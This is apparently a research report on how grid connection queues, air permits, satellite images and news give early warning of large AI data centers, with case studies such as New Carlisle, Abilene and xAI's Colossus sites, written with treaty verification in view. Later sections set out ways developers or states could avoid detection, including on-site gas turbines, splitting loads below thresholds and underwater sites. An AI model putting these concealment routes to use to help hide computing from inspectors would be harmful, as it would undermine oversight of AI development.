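The applicants' names would not have led anyone to OpenAI, but TCEQ gives each site a permanent number. The number RN112029061 appears on both summaries and on TCEQ's *Federal Operating Permit Program Application for Permit Revision/Renewal* (2025), which the association dated August 15, 2025. A researcher who found one filing could use the number to find the others, whichever company had signed them.

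The site number helps only if the data center itself is the registered site. When VoltaGrid, a power supplier, applied to run gas engines for a different project near Abilene, TCEQ listed the power plant under VoltaGrid's name and described the customer as "a nearby data center". The summary includes a street address, so an investigator could still find the place.

The Abilene permits did not give early notice of Stargate. OpenAI announced the venture in January 2025, the same month as Crusoe's application, and said construction was under way in Texas. In September 2025, Crusoe and OpenAI announced that the first 200 MW were running.

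The permits are also a poor guide to the campus's total demand. Crusoe finished 360 MW of on-site generation in January 2026, according to Cleanview, while Epoch AI had forecast that the campus would pass 1 GW in July 2026. An observer who assumed the turbines were the site's whole supply would have underestimated its forecast demand by almost two-thirds.

Many Texas data centers are even harder to detect from public records. Companies can put some generators under a "permit by rule", a simplified permit designed for small polluters such as gas stations. The state keeps these permits on file, but experts told Floodlight that they require no environmental study, public notice or comment period. Floodlight's investigation found that at least 38 Texas data centers had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 backup diesel generators.

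### How Epoch AI finds and measures sites

Epoch AI has built a public database of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. It usually learns that a site exists from company announcements, news reports, social media, commercial databases or its own earlier list of computing clusters. Abilene was already on that list. The data firm Aterio reported the Goodnight site, and *The New York Times* alerted the researchers to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. While examining images of a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers noticed Amazon and Microsoft data centers nearby.

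Once they have a rough location, the researchers look for the buildings in satellite images and search local permit databases, often with AI tools. The images show what the company has built so far, while a permit application can also show the buildings and generators it plans to add, so Epoch AI calls permitting "one of the most reliable sources about future plans". In November 2025, it used construction progress and the schedules in permit applications to forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would open its first phase in March 2026 and be complete by September 2027.

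Companies can change their plans after filing them. Microsoft paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025. For equipment that is already running, a recent image is better evidence than an old permit.

The researchers estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment or, if known, from the number and type of its chips. They compare the estimate with any capacity that the company reports or a permit lists.

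Epoch AI had six estimates of the capacity of each building at Abilene, some reported directly and others calculated. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. For a campus of eight such buildings, the low estimate would give 1.1 GW, the high one 1.5 GW and the chosen one about 1.2 GW. The 0.4 GW difference between the low and high estimates is as large as many whole data centers, even though Abilene is one of the best-documented sites in the world. Epoch AI expects its estimates of the power used by computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

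The database started with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so the database is probably missing between 21% and 70% of the world's AI computing. The interval is wide partly because the calculation also depends on an estimate of all the AI chips in use worldwide.

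Epoch AI expects some of the missing computing to be in data centers under 100 MW, which attract less attention but may add up to a lot. The database is also mostly American, although coverage elsewhere is growing. It lists a planned site only after construction has started and the project looks likely to succeed, so it omits proposals that exist only as utility applications.

### How many sites would grid records have revealed?

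Epoch AI's account of its discoveries suggests the number would be small. None of the four examples above began with a utility filing or a grid plan. The older list that included Abilene relied mainly on company disclosures and media reports. Epoch AI does use grid documents, such as MISO's list of new loads from 2024, to research a site, but that is easier when the researcher already knows which part of the country to search.

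This also biases the database toward sites that companies have announced. The database may miss sites that appear only in a regulator's docket. So the 46% measures what good researchers can find with news, images and permits together, not how many sites someone would find from grid records alone.

A stricter test of the cases above is whether someone with no tip could have used a utility or grid record to find a large new load, and roughly where it was, before the company confirmed it. In Richland Parish, they could have done so 35 days ahead, although the application did not name Meta. For the 2026 expansion, the lead was two days, and the newspaper notice gave only a region. In Abilene, they apparently could not have, because the public queue figures did not identify the site and the useful documents were air permits.

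Meta's demand in Louisiana was so large that Entergy needed new power plants, which the state had to approve. A smaller data center on a grid with spare capacity might need only a substation. The Louisiana settlement states that the substations Meta was paying for did not require certification under the state's transmission siting order. They appear in the docket because Entergy was seeking approval for the power plants at the same time.

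Permits would reveal more sites, but unevenly. Only some local governments put their permits online, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that state and local laws on what is public also vary. A county with no permits online may have no data centers, or it may not publish them.

A better test would take every site in Epoch AI's database and find the earliest grid record that someone could have recognized without knowing the company's name. Even that would probably overstate the success rate, because the database contains only sites that somebody has already found. An unbiased rate would need a list of sites compiled without public records, for example from utilities' confidential customer files.

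## How much warning the records give

Warning time runs from the day outsiders could first read a record to the day the site begins computing. Using more convenient dates, such as the day a developer applied for power or the day a campus reached full size, can make the estimate wrong by years.

### Choosing the two dates

The filing date shows how long the utility has known about a project, but outsiders may learn of it much later or not at all. ERCOT does not publish individual applications, but investors could read Entergy's Louisiana application the day after it was filed. In PJM's region, transmission companies post slides about a customer's request ten days before they discuss it at a public meeting, according to PJM's *Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee* (2023). The slides omit the date the customer applied, so outsiders cannot tell how long the utility has known.

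When the warning period starts also depends on who is reading the records. A government with the right to inspect utility files could count from the application. A researcher who checks PJM's website four times a year could lose up to three months of warning.

Warning time should be measured to when the first computing starts running, because large campuses open in phases and the first phase can be enormous. Epoch AI estimates that the first buildings at the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, more than any other data center it tracked at the time. That is about three times the computing behind Grok 4. Outsiders could have read the first grid record 20 months before those buildings opened, 29 months before the campus passed roughly 1 GW and 53 months before its forecast completion in March 2028. Anyone measuring to completion would have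 thought years remained when the site could already train a leading model.

If an agreement covered only sites above a certain size, the warning period would end on the day a site passed that size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the first building there opened in April 2024 with about 40,000 H100-equivalents. The campus had about 65,000 in October 2025. With a threshold of 100,000, the warning period for Omaha would be at least 18 months longer than if it ended when computing began.

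### New Carlisle, record by record

Amazon owns the chips at the campus in New Carlisle, a small town west of South Bend, and the AI company Anthropic uses them. AEP, which owns the high-voltage lines nearby, presents its plans for new customers at PJM meetings in two steps. It first presents the "need" (what the customer wants) and later the "solution" (what AEP would build).

AEP's slides for the October 31, 2023 meeting contained only two short sentences about the project. A customer, which the slides did not name, wanted service for a 1,500 MW data center in the New Carlisle area, starting by December 15, 2026. PJM's revision history shows that the slides went online on October 21.

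In November 2023, a company called Razor5 got clearance to buy the land, according to Data Center Dynamics' *800-acre data center campus planned in northern Indiana*. This would count as a warning only if the public could read the decision at the time. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 9, 2024. Later that month, the county's plan commission recommended industrial zoning for 640 acres, and the county's development director mentioned a possible data center for "a major company", according to the local public radio station, WVPE (2024).

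Papers that the county council received on April 9 for a proposed tax reduction put the investment at $11 billion, according to WVPE's *Razor5 project could total $11 billion in investment, documents say* (2024). By then local rumor held that Amazon was behind the project, and Amazon confirmed this on April 25. When AEP presented its first solution on June 4, the request had shrunk to 1,100 MW, according to PJM's *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2024). On October 1, the Indiana Department of Environmental Management posted a draft air permit. Its *Notice of Public Meeting* (2024) names Amazon Data Services and gives a street address.

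Epoch AI estimates that the first seven buildings were operating by June 23, 2025, which is 611 days, or 20 months, after October 21, 2023. The other warning times come from the same subtraction.

| Readable from | Record | What it revealed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 21, 2023 | PJM slides on the need | 1,500 MW data center near the town | 20 months |
| February 9, 2024 | Satellite images | Land clearing | 16 months |
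| February 22, 2024 | News of the rezoning | Parcels and a possible data center | 16 months |
| April 9, 2024 | Tax papers | $11 billion investment | 14 months |
| April 25, 2024 | Amazon's announcement | The owner | 14 months |
| June 4, 2024 | PJM slides on the solution | New grid equipment, 1,100 MW | 13 months |
| October 1, 2024 | Draft air permit | The owner and a street address | 9 months |

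The grid record was the earliest by almost four months, and it came six months before Amazon's confirmation, compared with 35 days in the Louisiana case. But it was the vaguest about the owner and the exact place. An inspector who insisted on an official record with a company name and an address would have had 9 months' warning.

Nobody outside Amazon knows exactly when the computers started running. Epoch AI estimated June 23 because the roofs had been complete for more than five months. Data Center Dynamics' *St. Joseph County leaders approve $11bn Amazon data center in Indiana* fits this estimate, as it reported that construction was under way and that four buildings should be finished by the end of the year. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. If the computers started as late as that interview, the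 records gave 24 months of warning.

The date in the request implied 38 months of warning, but the first buildings opened about 18 months before that date, so the actual warning was about 20 months. PJM's *TEAC* (2024) still listed December 15, 2026, as the projected date for the two new 345-kilovolt stations that AEP designed for the site, so probably either the first buildings got their power some other way or AEP finished part of the work early. If the first buildings had a separate connection, an earlier grid record may exist, and the warning would then be longer than 20 months.

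Later phases left their own records. In November 2024 AEP presented another request from a New Carlisle customer, for 437 MW by March 2027, according to PJM's *TEAC* (2024). With the 1,100 MW, that makes 1,537 MW, close to the original figure, but AEP did not identify the customer. Amazon also holds an air permit for a second address on the edge of town, which someone following only the first permit would have missed. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026) describes a planned change to the generators there.

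For the next 14 buildings, Epoch AI uses an air permit that Amazon filed in May 2026 and forecasts that they will open in March 2028, 22 months after the filing. The forecast is shaky because it relies on foundations that Epoch AI says were visible in May 2026, while its own entry for June 3 describes the ground there as bare. If the June entry is right, the buildings will probably open later than forecast.

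The order of records can differ even within one county. WVPE's *County Council OKs rezoning for data center on Granger farmland* (2024) reported that in May 2024 the council rezoned 900 acres for a data center in Granger, on the other side of South Bend. Local news gave earlier warning there than grid plans did. AEP's slides about a 1,000 MW data center in the Granger area went online more than four months later, with first power requested for December 2027.

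### How long the grid takes

PJM says a large-load study now takes about two years, and it proposed 12 months in its November 2026 filing. AEP's slides allow a partial check because they show when AEP presented each need and each solution. At New Carlisle, the first solution came seven months after the need and the revised one came after eleven. The gap was about eight months for a request in Ormet, Ohio (PJM, *AEP Supplemental Projects*, 2025), and 18 months for a 96 MW expansion in New Albany, Ohio (a different 2025 PJM deck with the same title). A 450 MW industrial customer in West Virginia waited 19 months (an earlier October 2023 edition of PJM's *Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee*, 2023). The whole process took longer in each case, because these gaps leave out any study done before AEP presented the need.

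Construction usually takes longer than the study. AEP allowed 26 months from the revised New Carlisle solution to the opening of its two stations. It allowed 37 months for a 90 MW factory nearby, which needs a new station and 2.8 miles of line. The factory's owner first wanted power in December 2025, but PJM's *Western Sub Regional RTEP* (2025) gives the new date as May 2028. In New Haven, at the other end of northern Indiana, a customer asked for 480 MW by November 2026 and 1,200 MW by July 2029. AEP plans to expand one station, build another and rebuild two double-circuit lines of about 3.7 miles each. The work should be complete only in July 2029, 56 months after AEP presented the plan. AEP rejected a higher-voltage design partly because it would have taken longer.

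Long transmission lines take even longer. *Olive-Reynolds 345 kV Transmission Line Rebuild*, a fact sheet from AEP's local subsidiary, Indiana Michigan Power, gives a schedule of early 2027 to summer 2031 for rebuilding 68 miles of line that start at a New Carlisle substation. According to Quartz (2026), new US transmission takes 5 to 10 years to plan, permit and switch on, compared with 18 to 36 months for a large data center.

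Equipment causes some of the delay. Large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, about two and a half years, and the transformers that connect power plants took 144 weeks, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that Quartz cited via *POWER* magazine. A utility with a spare transformer or a developer who ordered one before applying can beat the average. An order placed before any public record appears does not lengthen the warning.

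The longest waits for a grid connection are in crowded cities. Archdesk's *Global AI data center construction 2026* gives about 8 years in London and 10 in Amsterdam for a new 50 MW site. These figures are only rough, because Archdesk sells software to builders and took them from the property firm JLL.

Customers often ask for power sooner than the grid can supply it. Texas had more than 200 GW of requests under study in October 2025, and most of those projects aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*, a bulletin from the state's grid reliability organization. That was about two and a half years away, roughly the time AEP needs for one large connection.

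### How long the buildings take

In November 2025 Epoch AI found that the data centers in its database took 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power. This is the best public measurement of building speed, but it doesn't measure warning time, because a site can compute for a year or more before it reaches 1 GW.

Epoch AI records three dates for each site. It dates the start of construction from when satellite images or local permits show land clearing or building work. It dates the start of operation from when documents or images point to a working building. By default, this is 150 days after the roof is complete, to allow time for installing racks and networks, but if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits until it sees the equipment. The third date is that of the earliest evidence that the site has passed 1 GW.

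Each date is approximate. Sharp satellite images are sporadic, and clouds can hide the ground in the coarser ones taken about every three days. A site may already be at 1.2 or 1.5 GW when the next permit or image shows that it has passed 1 GW. Some companies also call a building "operational" when it draws power, and others when its computers are running.

The range consisted largely of forecasts. Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW during 2026. The one-year end of the range was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site, which missed that date by at least two months, according to Epoch AI's later estimates. New Carlisle was also later than Epoch AI's forecast of 1 GW in January 2026. Newer figures suggest it reached 1 GW in March, 25 months after land clearing began. Epoch AI now says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Its *Data centers* covered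 99 sites at the end of November 2026.

The 150-day allowance looks short for some buildings. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI dated one roof to May 10, 2025, and judged the building operational by December 23, more than seven months later. It allowed about nine months for two other buildings. A building can also look finished before it is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW building at Vineland that had all its cooling units on the roof and a reported startup date of October 2025. The units were uniformly cold, so the building was not yet running.

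SynMax sells satellite monitoring to energy traders and planners, so its figures are vendor data. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) followed 138 US projects due in 2025 and found that building times had fallen by about five months, with large campuses going up as fast as smaller sites. SynMax did not publish the median in months, and it excluded the fastest projects from it, including Meta projects that housed computers in fabric tents while the permanent buildings were unfinished. At one tent site, the first structures stood eight weeks after land clearing. These fast projects matter most to an inspector because they leave the least time to react.

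SynMax also found that nearly 600 projects, totaling over 30 GW, had claimed opening dates in 2026, but it expected about 200 of them, totaling around 10 GW, to open that year.

### Warning by type of record

The table below combines the dated cases from Indiana, Louisiana, Texas and Nebraska. The observed column shows the time until computing began at sites that have opened, using Epoch AI's estimates where the company gave no date. The forecast column uses the dates customers or Epoch AI expect.

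| Record | Observed warning | Forecast warning | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| State docket for new power plants | | 38 months | Richland Parish |
| PJM slides on a customer's need | 20 months | 38 months | New Carlisle; Granger |
| Rezoning | 16 months | 43 months | New Carlisle; Granger |
| Land clearing in satellite images | 15 to 28 months | | Abilene, New Carlisle, Omaha |
| Tax papers | 14 months | | New Carlisle |
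| PJM slides on the solution | 13 months | | New Carlisle |
| Air permit | 8 to 9 months | 22 months | Abilene, New Carlisle; New Carlisle expansion |
| Finished roof | 5 to 9 months | | New Carlisle |
| ERCOT's queue totals | None for a single site | | Texas |

The observed warnings are mostly shorter than the forecasts, partly because of selection. The observed column includes only projects that have already opened, so a project that became public in late 2023 appears there only if it opened quickly. Some of the forecast sites may never open. Two of the air-permit figures are upper limits because they are measured from the day the company filed, which may be before the application was public.

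The observed numbers are safer for planning an inspection system. Based on them, the best grid record appears to give somewhat more than a year and a half of warning, and a permit under a year.

### What shortens the warning

A long queue gives more warning because a developer has to join it, and leave a record, long before the site can run. The effect depends on which part of the project is slowest. Counting from the day of the application, a site can start once the grid connection and the buildings are both ready, so:

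warning time = the later of (grid ready, buildings ready) − the time until the record is readable

The numbers in this example are invented. All are months after the application.

| Situation | Grid ready | Buildings ready | Record readable | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year study, two years of grid construction | 48 | 24 | 3 | 45 |
| One-year study, two years of grid construction | 36 | 24 | 3 | 33 |
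| One-year study, six months of grid construction | 18 | 24 | 3 | 21 |
| Two-year study, record published when it ends | 48 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| One-year study, record published when it ends | 36 | 24 | 12 | 24 |

Cutting the study from two years to one, as PJM proposes, removes 12 months of warning in the first two rows. In the third row, the grid is ready before the buildings, so speeding up the connection further makes no difference. The same reform could matter less in Texas, as the last two rows show. If outsiders learn of a project only when ERCOT publishes its transmission plan after the study, shortening the study doesn't reduce their warning.

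Faster procedures could also change when developers apply. A company that expects a four-year wait has reason to apply before it has chosen a tenant or a chip. With a one-year wait, it can apply later, when its plans are firmer. Requests would then appear in the records later, but fewer of them would be speculative, so an inspector could more easily choose which sites to visit.

The formula assumes that the developer needs a new connection, but a company that takes over a site with enough spare capacity may never file a large-load request. OpenAI's Stargate project in Lordstown, Ohio, can probably use the substation of a Foxconn plant, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Meta's Prometheus campus, also in Ohio, began in 2017 as an ordinary data center and switched to AI in early 2025, GlobeSt reported. Epoch AI's first estimate of AI computing there is for October 2025. An outsider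 would have learned about the data center years earlier from the old connection, but not about the AI chips, so the useful warning was well under a year.

On-site power can also shorten the warning that grid records give. If a developer brings in gas turbines, the buildings can open before the utility has finished its work, and the first public sign may be an air permit or a satellite image of the turbines. Crusoe applied for an air permit for its Abilene generators eight months before the first 200 MW were running.

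## Data centers that start without a new grid connection

Some developers avoid waiting for a new grid connection by burning gas in their own turbines or engines. Others build beside an existing power plant, or take over the connection of a factory or cryptocurrency mine. A few plan to stay off the grid altogether.

The long waits for grid connections that give outsiders early warning of new data centers also push developers to start without a new connection. AEP's Ohio utility signed no new data-center agreements from March 2023 to July 2025 while it studied an expected 30 GW of extra demand, according to Cleanview's chief executive, Michael Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*. He estimates that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, opening a 300 MW site one year early is worth at least $3 billion, enough to pay for many inefficient generators.

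### Colossus 1 in Memphis

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce unexpectedly announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build a supercomputer in the city, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. xAI began bringing in mobile gas generators the same month. Thomas says it switched on the first processors by early September, about four months after site work began. He estimates that the same project in Virginia would have waited until 2031 for a grid connection.

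xAI did not apply for an air permit first, because an exemption let the turbines run for 364 days without one. It later asked the county health department to approve 15 turbines, while the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, put the number on site at up to 35. xAI then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

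Utility records did not contribute to the discovery in any of these accounts. In June 2025, nine months after the first processors started, xAI was still paying for a $35 million substation for the city's utility. A press announcement gave the public about three months' warning.

### Colossus 2 and the turbines across the border

xAI put the power plant for its second large data center in Memphis across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Its subsidiary MZX Tech bought land there in July 2025, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) in its lawsuit over the plant's turbines. The land is a former Duke Energy power plant site about a mile from the data center (Oladimeji, 2026). Epoch AI suggested that xAI crossed the border "possibly to obtain faster regulatory approval," TechSpot reported.

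On July 25 an xAI vice president emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the plan, and officials replied four days later. Their *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025) classified the turbines as "mobile," because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary," because each would leave within 12 months. The officials concluded that xAI therefore needed no air permit, and the first three turbines arrived on August 1.

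| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Capacity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | | Consultant's emails to the regulator |
| September 10, 2025 | 18 planned | 400.5 MW | Consultant's emails |
| October 31, 2025 | 18, at least 9 of them running | | Aerial and thermal photographs |
| December 18, 2025 | 27 planned | At least 495 MW | Consultant's emails |
| April 7, 2026 | At least 27 | At least 495 MW | Satellite images |
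| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | State regulator's count |

The first five rows come from the NAACP's complaint, and the last comes from Gaffney (2026), *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The two 2025 capacity figures are not comparable because the complaint uses a lower output for the same turbine models than the consultant did. By the complaint's figures, the first 18 turbines would produce about 360 MW.

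Outsiders learned of the plan about a week after the regulator's letter, when *The Daily Memphian* reported the approval and described pollution modeling by MZX Tech that Mississippi had released under its public records law, according to the blog 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven*. Less than three months after the article, thermal photographs showed turbines running. The article gave about five months' warning if the data center began operating in January 2026, the date given by Skidmore (2026) in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*.

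Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines, with 1.2 GW of capacity, in March 2026, when as many as 27 turbines were reportedly already running without a permit, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* (2026). In July, regulators counted 69 turbines, more than double the number xAI had acknowledged. Because the permanent turbines were late, the state let some temporary ones run for five months past the 12-month limit, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

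A court may close this loophole. On October 30, 2026, a federal judge found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules and let the NAACP's case proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). If that reading stands, a company planning a similar plant in the state would have to apply for a permit before installing it. Mississippi opens major polluters' applications to public comment, so outsiders would regain some warning.

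The grid connection was the last step. In late November 2026, about ten months after the January start, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) announced that it had connected Colossus 2. Musk said the link would supply almost 1 GW, which TVA did not confirm. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that as of November 29 TVA had published no capacity, date or line for the project, and that the last approval it had documented was for "above 100 MW." A researcher relying on TVA's records could have underestimated the connection by a factor of almost ten.

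### How much planned capacity relies on on-site power

Thomas has the most detailed US estimate. He used permits, company filings and satellite images to identify 59 data centers that plan about 90 GW of on-site power, more than 25% of all planned US data-center capacity. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, an earlier edition, counted 46 sites and 56 GW, or roughly 30%. The share fell because other planned capacity grew faster. Dividing on-site power by its share suggests that total planned capacity rose from about 190 GW to somewhat under 360 GW.

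A separate count by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, supports this scale. It found about 114 GW of on-site gas power planned worldwide across 115 projects, almost 90% of them in the United States (Bloomberg, *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*, 2026).

Most of this capacity is still only planned. In mid-2026, about 2 GW was operating in the United States, 1.1 GW was under construction and 32 GW had permits. The remaining 53 GW was only announced or in early planning. The two Colossus sites accounted for 1,498 MW of the operating capacity, or three-quarters of it. Thomas expects the operating total to reach about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later, depending mainly on permits and construction delays.

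The 25% also overstates how much will stay out of the queues, because many developers want a grid connection later. Meta's plant in El Paso, Texas, should run off-grid for five years and may then join the local utility's system. In Bowling Green, Ohio, Meta's planned gas plant is a few hundred feet from a large substation, and the company has told local officials that it will pay for new transmission lines. Utilities will probably receive connection requests for these sites, but perhaps only after the computers start running.

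### Which records remain

On-site power can eliminate the need for a utility study, a transmission plan and a power-plant docket, or delay them until after the data center opens. The developer still needs fuel and generating equipment.

Air permits are the best substitute for queue entries, and they can be more informative. On November 13, 2026, Texas regulators received an application for about 4.3 GW of fuel cells at a SpaceX data center. Reuters' *SpaceX to use Bloom fuel cells for Texas AI data center* reports that, according to the filing, the site would train an AI model for the company's planned satellite network. Few queue documents state a site's purpose so plainly. The press reported the application 17 days after it was filed.

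Permits fail as an early warning when a state exempts the equipment, as Mississippi did, or decides quickly and with little publicity. A 2025 Ohio law allows approval of on-site power plants in 45 days with no public notice or hearing. Permits can also be incomplete. Thomas found no battery plans in the permits for Meta's gas plants in New Albany, Ohio, although satellite images showed storage containers there.

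**Gas supply** is hard to conceal at this scale. A 1 GW plant that converts 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns nearly 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, which normally has to be delivered by a large pipeline. The developer's gas contract may be private, but new pipelines often need government approval. New Mexico blocked one that would have supplied a 2.45 GW plant for Project Jupiter, a Stargate site, and the decision revealed the project's fuel needs and likely delay.

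**Turbine orders** can appear early but rarely identify a site. Crusoe ordered ten turbines in December 2024, nine months before the first 200 MW started at Abilene. It ordered 19 more in June 2025, but Thomas could not tell whether all the later equipment would go to Abilene. The data-center company Nebius agreed in May 2026 to install 328 MW of fuel cells at an undisclosed US site. Renting turbines may not require a new order, since the owner can move them from a previous customer. GE Vernova says it can install one of its trailer-mounted models in 14 days, so even a well-documented delivery may give only weeks of warning.

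### Data centers beside power plants

A data center can also connect directly to an existing power plant. The plant already has a grid connection, and power sent straight to the data center never crosses the public transmission network. Until recently, PJM's rules let a retail customer subtract an unlimited amount of on-site generation from its demand at one location. A 400 MW data center with 400 MW of its own generation could count as zero demand when PJM calculated transmission charges.

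On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that PJM's rules for co-located data centers were unclear and did not fully account for their demand in planning how much generation the region needed, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. FERC ordered PJM to offer three new services for customers that can limit how much they draw from the grid. One is temporary, for customers waiting for upgrades. The other two let a customer reserve a fixed amount of grid power, either guaranteed or interruptible.

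The order, which FERC largely upheld in June 2026, should give PJM much more information about these data centers. FERC accepted a 50 MW limit on the load a customer can subtract at one location, so the 400 MW data center above would count as 350 MW. Customers using the new services will need metering and data links that let PJM monitor their use. A power plant owner that wants to supply a data center must agree to a study and may not change its equipment until the process is complete. It must also name the customer that will take transmission service for the data center, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

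FERC said owners of existing plants must notify PJM publicly and identify the customer. This may be the most useful part for outsiders, although the name may belong to a power supplier rather than the company running the computers. FERC also told PJM to report each year on the new services and suggested listing megawatts by zone, which would be about as vague as ERCOT's queue totals.

The new rules leave several gaps. On-site generators with a contract in place by December 18, 2025, can keep the old rules until the contract ends. Some factories that produce both heat and power are exempt from the 50 MW limit. A plant owner that does not want to name its customer can disconnect the plant from PJM and supply the data center directly, and PJM can then no longer monitor either one. PJM proposed to start the new services only in June 2029, though FERC urged it to consider an earlier date.

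### Connections that already existed

A company that takes over a factory or a cryptocurrency mine also gets the site's permission to draw power, as Stargate probably has in Lordstown, Ohio. Mines are more like AI data centers than factories are, because they are already full of computers that run almost constantly. Bitcoin miners made up much of ERCOT's first wave of requests in 2022. If one of those sites now switched to AI, the original request would be several years old and for a different business, and the site's peak demand might hardly change.

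The old connection limits how much power the new owner can draw without another request. At 1.8 kW per chip, a 50 MW factory connection could support about 28,000 H100s, while a 300 MW mine could support about 167,000, more than xAI used for Grok 4. Conversions of large mines therefore matter more to an inspector than conversions of ordinary factories. Any new study that ERCOT required for the change of use would be confidential, so building permits for new cooling equipment would probably be easier to find.

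### Off-grid and underwater sites

Fully off-grid sites never appear in a grid connection queue. The largest proposals include Monarch in West Virginia, where the developer ordered 2 GW of gas engines for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027, and a Utah campus planned to reach 12 GW by 2032. Both are publicly known. Microsoft has signed up for much of Monarch, and the Utah developer is still looking for a tenant, so it has a strong reason to advertise.

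Putting a data center underwater would hide the building but not necessarily its power supply. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be easy to cool and that a submarine cable could deliver the 150 to 200 MW it needs, since such cables routinely carry gigawatts. A cable from shore would still need a large supply on land, so the site might leave an ordinary connection record at the coast. Using an offshore wind farm instead could avoid creating that record. One already provides most of the power for a partly submerged data center near Shanghai, though that site drew only 2.3 MW in May 2026.

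Maintenance is the main obstacle. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and many common repairs require someone to handle the equipment. Teague and colleagues think a wealthy state could overcome this at great cost.

An underwater data center is probably easiest to detect during construction. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables the site needs. Observers can track these ships by satellite and watch the few shipyards able to build the pressure vessels. This monitoring would not help if a state laid the cable before an agreement took effect or passed the work off as commercial. Teague and colleagues think a state is more likely to hide a data center on land, either underground or in a disguised industrial building.

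### How large the gap is

If Thomas's figures are right, on-site power could delay or remove the early warning from connection queues for about a quarter of planned US capacity. The share that never enters a queue should be much smaller, because many developers intend to connect later. Very little of the capacity planned with on-site power had opened by mid-2026, and at least three of the four operating sites had a grid connection or were getting one.

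Counting the sites that start without a grid connection understates the gap in early warning, because on-site power suits training sites, which a treaty on advanced AI would most need to find. Thomas notes that training can tolerate brief power failures because a run can restart from a saved point, whereas customers notice immediately when a chatbot goes offline. If all the turbines at the two Colossus sites ran at once, their 1,498 MW could power roughly 830,000 H100s, eight times the computing behind Grok 4.

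Tracking air permits as well as grid queues would catch many of these projects, including SpaceX's in Texas, but neither Colossus site had an air permit when it started. The best available record for Colossus 2 was a regulator's letter, which gave three to five months' warning, compared with 20 months from the grid plans for New Carlisle.

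## Splitting a load across small requests and several sites

A developer that wants grid power can stay out of the large-load records by keeping each request below the local threshold. Grid operators guard against this by adding up the load at each site, but their thresholds and definitions of a site differ.

### What counts as one large load

| Grid operator | Size that counts | Load that the operator adds together |
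|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | 75 MW | Facilities at a single site behind one or more common connection points |
| PJM, proposed November 2026 | 50 MW | Load at a single location |
| NYISO (New York), proposed November 2026 | 50 MW | Load at one site, or within two miles and two electrical buses |
| SPP (central states), accepted January 2026 | 50 MW, or 10 MW on lines of 69 kilovolts or less | Load at a single site with one or more shared connection points |

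The New York entry comes from Holland & Knight, the PJM entry from The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), and the SPP entry from Climate Solutions Law, a legal blog. In October 2025, the US Secretary of Energy proposed a lower figure, 20 MW, for national rules. FERC's June 2026 orders instead let each region define large loads, according to Mondaq's *FERC Issues Landmark Show Cause Orders On Large Load Interconnection*.

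In Texas, two 60 MW buildings that share a substation count as one 120 MW load. But ERCOT's definition gives no distance and does not mention ownership. If the two buildings stood on neighboring plots with separate substations, they would count as one load only if the utility regarded them as one site.

New York's proposal is more precise, as NYISO would combine loads that are no more than two miles and two buses apart and in the same capacity region. A bus is a junction in the grid where lines and transformers meet. Two 30 MW data centers a mile apart on adjacent buses would count as one 60 MW large load. If they were three miles apart, neither would count as a large load.

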